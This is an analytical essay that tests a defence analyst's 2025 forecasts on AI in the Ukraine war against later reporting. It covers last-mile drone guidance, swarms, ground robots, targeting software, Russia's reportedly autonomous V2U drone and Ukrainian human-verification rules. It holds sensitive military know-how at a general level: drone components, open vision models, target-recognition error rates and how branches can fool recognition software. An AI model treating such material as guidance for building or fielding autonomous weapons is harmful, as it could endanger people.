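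Ukrainian firms spent much of the year putting last-mile guidance on more kinds of aircraft. In April the government approved another drone with TFL-1 for military service, and Smith wrote that this opened the way to large-scale purchases. In July DroneXL described the same module on the Kolibri, an FPV drone with a claimed range of 40 kilometers. *Ukrainian Skazheny Interceptor With Terminal Guidance Codified for Service* (Safronov, 2026) reports that the ministry approved a guided interceptor. This is better evidence of technical progress, since following another aircraft is usually harder than following a truck. But approval only allows the army to buy the drone, and is weak evidence of how it performs in combat.

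The Fourth Law has raised funds from Axon, the American maker of Tasers, and Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Maker TFL Secures Funding from EU, US, and Canadian Investors* reports on other backers. The Fourth Law says it designed its module for production at a rate of hundreds of thousands a month, but that doesn't show how many it has sold. Ukraine's defense industry attracted $6.7 billion in international support in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. That sum covers all kinds of weapons, so it doesn't show whether AI research got the increase that Bondar thought necessary.

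Ukraine also has training data that its start-ups could not have downloaded. Forces News, a British military news service, reported that by 2024 the country had collected about 2 million hours, or 228 years, of drone video, which it uses to train its models. Britain is paying for an AI center inside the Ukrainian defense ministry, and Ukraine has offered to share its data with allies. Good data can make a small model much more reliable without any major advance in the underlying technology. Bondar understated this advantage in her remark about open-source technology, although she had described the data at length in her March report.

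So far, her forecast has held up fairly well for what Ukrainian start-ups could do on their own. It was less accurate about what Ukrainian soldiers would have, because allies could supply more advanced systems. Limits on how sophisticated the systems could be also didn't restrict how many could be built, and the spread of last-mile guidance in 2026 depended more on production than on invention.

### Swarms

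In March 2025 Bondar wrote that Ukraine was experimenting with drone swarms on a small scale, and that true swarms would need substantial advances in algorithms and communications.

Two months later she described a "mothership", a fixed-wing drone that carries up to six FPVs over Russian positions, releases them and relays their signals. She said this came close to swarming. That same month, a Ukrainian start-up reported that its GOGOL-M mothership had flown its first autonomous missions, in a trial against Russian targets. Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, said such a drone could deliver two FPVs up to 300 kilometers away and that the FPVs could find their own targets. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the drone really was. A drone that carries others is not a swarm by Bondar's definition unless the drones coordinate with each other.

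In June 2026 ordinary practice was still far from swarming. *Defining Autonomy*, by Bondar and Mande, reports that a typical strike mission had one pilot per drone and that sending one FPV to a target took three to six people. Bondar co-wrote this later account, so it is a weak test of her earlier one. It also describes the typical mission, and some units may have gone well beyond it. Her caution was justified for the army as a whole, but it is unclear whether the best units are still only experimenting.

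### Ground robots and sea drones

Bondar called autonomy on land and at sea the next major challenge. Flying drones meet few obstacles, but ground robots have to cross mud, craters and debris, and one got stuck at Lyptsi. In March 2025 she found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to work on autonomous navigation for ground vehicles. In May she added that armed ground robots were the least useful kind because they could not shoot accurately on the move. Ground robots were most useful for carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded.

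The number of ground robots has since grown quickly. The armed forces received almost 15,000 in 2025, according to UNN. Bodnar (2026), in *Since the start of 2026, the Ministry of Defence has procured more*, reports that by July 2026 the ministry had ordered more than 22,000 that year, almost twice the total for 2025. That implies a 2025 total of roughly 11,000, which is lower than UNN's figure, probably because one counts deliveries and the other contracts.

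Autonomy has advanced much less. Bondar and Mande wrote in *Defining Autonomy* that ground robots and uncrewed boats still depended on a continuous link to an operator. Ukraine's sea drones use Starlink satellite internet for this, which had let them attack Russian ships 300 to 400 kilometers away and made autonomy less urgent. Companies have started working on the problem for land vehicles. Farsight Vision presented a navigation module with a laser sensor for ground robots in October 2026 (Sudolsky, 2026, *Farsight Vision unveils navigation module for UGVs*), but this product launch does not show that soldiers were using it. Bondar was right that this step would be hard.

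She also told Nover that aerial and ground robots would start making decisions together in "the nearest future". These robots do work together more often. Bondar and Mande describe joint operations by air, ground and sea drones to move supplies, evacuate casualties and lay or clear mines. But they describe the machines as tied to operators, which implies that people do the coordinating. Shared decision-making, the bolder part of her forecast, does not appear to be routine.

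### Software that proposes targets

In her March 2025 report, Bondar also wrote that AI tools for commanders would "soon" propose targets in order of priority, point out missing resources and identify the best weapon for each threat.

Part of this already existed. By June 2025, an AI system called Avengers was helping to pick out targets in live drone video, and operators could send them through Delta to strike units, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Another Delta application helped drone crews plan missions and avoid friendly fire. Deciding which of fifty targets matters most and what to attack it with is harder than finding and forwarding a target, because it also requires knowing the commander's aims and every available weapon.

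A year later, Bondar and Mande listed Delta's functions as keeping drones out of each other's way, telling friend from foe, analyzing live video and sending secure messages. They wrote that command software in modern warfare could already assign targets, but they did not describe Delta ranking targets or choosing weapons for Ukrainian commanders. Delta may have such functions, since their list was short and Ukraine has good reason to keep these tools secret. Public evidence shows that software helps Ukrainian commanders find targets, but it does not confirm Bondar's forecast that software would "soon" do the harder job of prioritizing them.

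## Was she right that weapons choosing their own targets were still far off?

Software that ranks targets for a commander still leaves the decision to a person. In her March 2025 report for CSIS, Bondar wrote that autonomy in the strict American sense, with weapons choosing and attacking targets on their own, was "not yet present on the battlefield" in this war. She told Nover that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment". She also wrote that people still decided whether to strike, and that they might later move to higher-level supervision without giving up control.

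Each of these claims could be false even if the rest were true. A single secret test would disprove the claim that autonomy was absent, even if regular use was still far off. An army could also own weapons that can choose their own targets but forbid its soldiers to use them that way.

### Why she thought it was far off

Bondar thought such weapons were still far off mainly because their software was unreliable. She told Nover that a developer could already build a drone that finds and attacks a target by giving it one chip for recognizing targets and another for flying by itself. Ukrainian forces did not allow this because the software too often marked things as targets that were not. In one case it classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody was killed, but the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not hand such decisions to a machine. In her report, she added that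 AI models are black boxes, so operators cannot predict how they will behave in combat.

Small error rates matter much more when a drone searches for targets by itself. Last-mile guidance only has to follow the object a pilot has picked, but a drone searching an area has to classify everything it passes. Suppose it examines 200 people and vehicles, four of them real targets, and recognizes all four but mistakes 2 percent of the rest for targets. It would then have about four false targets as well, so if it attacked everything it identified as a target, about half of its attacks would be wrong.

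Bondar said that Ukraine kept a person in the loop more for safety than for ethics. Unlike a principled objection to machines killing people, that reason disappears once the software makes fewer mistakes than the soldier. Her expectation that people would keep control therefore depended on error rates, which neither army publishes.

### The V2U

In April 2026 Bondar reported that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat. The V2U is a propeller-driven attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometers. She based her finding on four kinds of evidence:

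- Drones that Ukrainian forces intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link, so no operator could have steered them or approved a strike.
- The drone carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, powerful enough to analyze video on board. It reportedly runs YOLOv5, an openly available neural network for detecting objects.
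- In May 2025 a group of seven reportedly left its planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked.
- The drones have distinctive markings on their wings, which may let their cameras recognize one another without radio. Bondar called this interpretation inferential.

The attack in May is the only one she describes in any detail. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) traces the account to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who works closely with the military and has inspected recovered V2Us. He said the drones struck in the village of Velykyi Burluk, near a parcel company's depot and a market. If the drones did choose these targets, the software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because both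 armies use them.

This evidence is inconclusive because it comes from two versions of the drone. The V2Us that Ukraine examined in the weeks after the May attack had modems, and according to Long War Journal an operator could fly them manually over the mobile network. A person may therefore have picked the targets at Velykyi Burluk. The later drones had no link to a person, but Bondar describes no attack in which one of them clearly chose what to hit. They may have been flying to preset coordinates.

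Nearly all the technical evidence also comes from the Ukrainian side. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency called autonomous target selection the key feature of a new Russian drone, Hubina (2025) reported in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. The agency published its findings on a portal about foreign parts in Russian weapons, and evidence of an alarming drone strengthens the case for sanctions. Bondar checked her open sources against interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, but those soldiers were not independent of the Ukrainian military.

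Her account of the software is also hard to follow. YOLOv5 normally labels each object it detects, for example as a "car" or "person", but she writes that the V2U relies on contrast, shape and motion rather than this kind of classification. Still, a drone that attacks whatever stands out would meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which doesn't require accurate target selection.

Her skepticism about other claims of Russian autonomy counts in her favor. In the same report she found no evidence that the drone maker Kronshtadt had fielded its advertised swarms. She also doubted that a Lancet attack drone had steered itself into a Ukrainian naval drone, because specialists who studied the footage thought a person was flying it. The source of the V2U claim also counts in her favor, since it came from the people who had taken the drone apart and not from its manufacturer. In 2024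 the analyst Stacie Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense that Russian industry often made outlandish claims about its weapons, especially autonomous ones.

"Likely" therefore seems fair for the version without a modem. For the earlier version, "possibly" would be closer to the evidence.

If she is right, Russia could tolerate false positives without solving the problem. Ukrainian soldiers worried about drones attacking their own side, but a Russian drone searching 40 kilometers behind Ukrainian lines will find few Russians there. Bondar had good reason to call the software immature, but a military willing to accept its mistakes could still use it.

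Other assessments were more cautious. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War reported that the drone apparently needed no operator to authorize the final strike, but it described the launches as tests, in groups of two to six. At the reported rate of 30 to 50 drones a day, Russia would have launched 900 to 1,500 a month, a large number for a test. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concluded from more than a dozen interviews that nobody yet had a weapon combining navigation, detection, selection and attack. One interviewee, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, disagreed, saying both sides had the capability but did not use it widely. In September 2026 McAuliffe still described the drones in combat as semi-autonomous in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, but she thought hundreds or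 thousands of fully autonomous ones were plausible within a few years.

### Was her statement already out of date?

According to Long War Journal, Ukrainian intelligence first noticed the V2U at a military show in Kazan in September 2024, and its first known combat use was in the Sumy region in February 2025. Khomenko, in *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control*, also dates the first strikes to February, citing the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, and describes them as limited. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* mentions only "some indications" of use since February.

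The drone was probably in combat a few weeks before Bondar's report came out in March. If it chose its own targets from the beginning, she was already wrong to say that autonomy was absent. If it became autonomous only when Russia removed the modem, her statement stayed true for about seven months. She can hardly be blamed for missing the drone, since Beskrestnov and Defense Express did not describe it publicly until May. But her phrase "really far from actual deployment" looks too strong in either case.

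An older possible counterexample comes from the Ukrainian side. In June 2026 the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew toward Russian positions with no link to an operator and instructions to attack everything they found. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that the test killed two Russian soldiers and was a one-off. The journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places it near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it.

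According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Kokhanovskyy's account is the only evidence for these deaths. Nobody watched the attack through the drones' cameras. Operators flew over the area afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers" and a truck that had been hit. If his account is accurate, an autonomous weapon had killed people in this war some nine months before Bondar wrote that there was no such autonomy. But a single test would not contradict her view that deployment was far off. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law made a similar distinction, telling the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations but that there was no sign of mass deployment.

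Bondar does not seem to have treated the V2U as a correction to her earlier view. In the introduction to her April 2026 report, she wrote that fully autonomous weapons had been largely theoretical "until recently", which implies that the war had changed rather than her judgment of it. She also discussed the finding on a CSIS podcast, *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, but the episode notes list the V2U as a topic without mentioning a change of view.

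### Did encryption protect Ukraine's software lead?

In the spring of 2025 Bondar told Nover that Ukraine was still ahead of Russia, especially in software. It had more engineers, many of whom had worked for American companies before the war, and more of them had volunteered for the army. In her March report for CSIS, she added that encryption would help preserve the lead. Russia could copy a captured drone's hardware within weeks, but encrypted software would take much longer to reverse engineer.

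Good encryption would have made it harder for Ukrainian specialists to analyze the software from recovered V2U drones. They found signs in it that Russia was working on further versions, including one for deliveries.

But Russia could also erode Ukraine's lead without copying its code. Four months before Bondar's claim about encryption, executives in Ukraine's defense industry had told her that their technological edge was shrinking. In her November 2024 report for CSIS, she wrote that Russian forces had once needed a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation and might now need only two or three days. They were adapting with new tactics or technology of their own. For example, a crew can cover a tank with branches to confuse recognition software without knowing how the software works.

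Russia can also build its own software on freely available models, much as Ukrainian start-ups do. Bondar reported in 2026 that Russian developers were adapting open models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use, and the V2U reportedly uses an open vision network. Encryption protects what the Ukrainian start-ups add, such as training on secret combat footage, but anyone can download the underlying models. Russia also had the hardware to run such models. More than half of the 705 AI-related components that Bondar counted from recovered Russian drones came from companies based in the United States.

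By the fall of 2025 Russia had put simple AI guidance on a mass-produced attack drone, the Molniya. Bondar found that every version in mass production had basic AI functions as standard. The Molniya is made of foam and plywood, initially cost about $300, and has last-mile guidance. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, equal to more than a fifth of all the AI-guided drones Ukraine was known to have ordered in 2024.

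Russian software may still have been worse. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked on to an armored vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The institute also thought that Delta's store of combat data could give Ukraine an advantage in training AI, and that Russia would have to build a comparable system. Ukraine may therefore have been ahead in data and reliability. It is much harder to argue that Ukraine was ahead in deploying autonomy, and encryption did little to prevent Russia from catching up in deployment.

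### Did Hornets strike without human approval?

*The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, makes the clearest claim that Ukraine now regularly uses weapons that choose their own targets. It says that in June 2026 Hornet drones reportedly struck targets around Mariupol, on the supply routes to Crimea, "all without human intervention", but it gives no source for that phrase. The phrase could mean that the drones chose their targets, or only that they used last-mile guidance.

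Better sources do not settle the question. Rozouvan reports that the Hornet has an optical system for "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". That describes what the drone can do, but a person may still confirm the target before the attack. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, says Hornet-type drones home in on their targets semi-autonomously. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* says it is "very difficult to know" what part AI plays in the decision to strike. The manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, did not want to comment on how the drone is piloted. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) says the company doesn't disclose even general specifications.

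Public evidence shows that Ukraine has used thousands of drones that may be technically able to select and attack a target on their own, but not that Ukraine has let them do so. To find out, one would need to know whether a Hornet's operator still has a video link when the attack begins, and whether the drone waits for a command.

Some Ukrainian missions already fall between a person choosing the target and the weapon choosing it. The Decoder, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, describes strikes in which a person marks the area to attack and small groups of drones then coordinate which one will strike and when. Whether the person has chosen the target depends on how large the area is and what else is in it.

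### What Ukraine's rules require

When Bondar spoke to Nover, Ukraine had no binding rule on the subject, only a government white paper. By August 2026, the Defense Ministry's rules prohibited fully autonomous operation and required a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to UNITED24 Media, a government-backed outlet. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on using AI in the final stage of interception, but that can't be literally true, since the ministry has approved drones with last-mile guidance.

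Bondar expected this, and it is somewhat firmer than the informal consensus she had found. But UNITED24 Media also reported that Ukraine still had no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Officials have also been careful in their wording. Deputy Defense Minister Yuriy Myronenko, quoted in The Public's *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines*, said there were no fully autonomous combat systems yet, but Ukraine had "already partially implemented them in some devices".

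A person's approval can also become a formality. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's new AI center, said in the Associated Press article *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* that Ukraine had to make decisions faster than the enemy and that AI was a matter of survival. The less time an operator has, the harder it is to disagree with the software. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument" for this reason. That goes too far, because an operator who recognizes a Ukrainian soldier on the screen can still prevent a death, but it is fair to warn that requiring verification achieves little when the operator has two seconds to do it.

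If Bondar is right that Ukraine keeps people in the loop for safety, their role should shrink first where a mistake would do the least harm. Drones that intercept other drones are the obvious candidates, since their targets have nobody aboard and arrive quickly. Azhnyuk argues in The Public that a computer finds and attacks an incoming Shahed, Russia's main long-range attack drone, faster than a person can. A mistake could do the most harm in long-range strikes inside Russia, where The Kyiv Independent saw "no chance" that Ukraine would let drones select their own targets any time soon.
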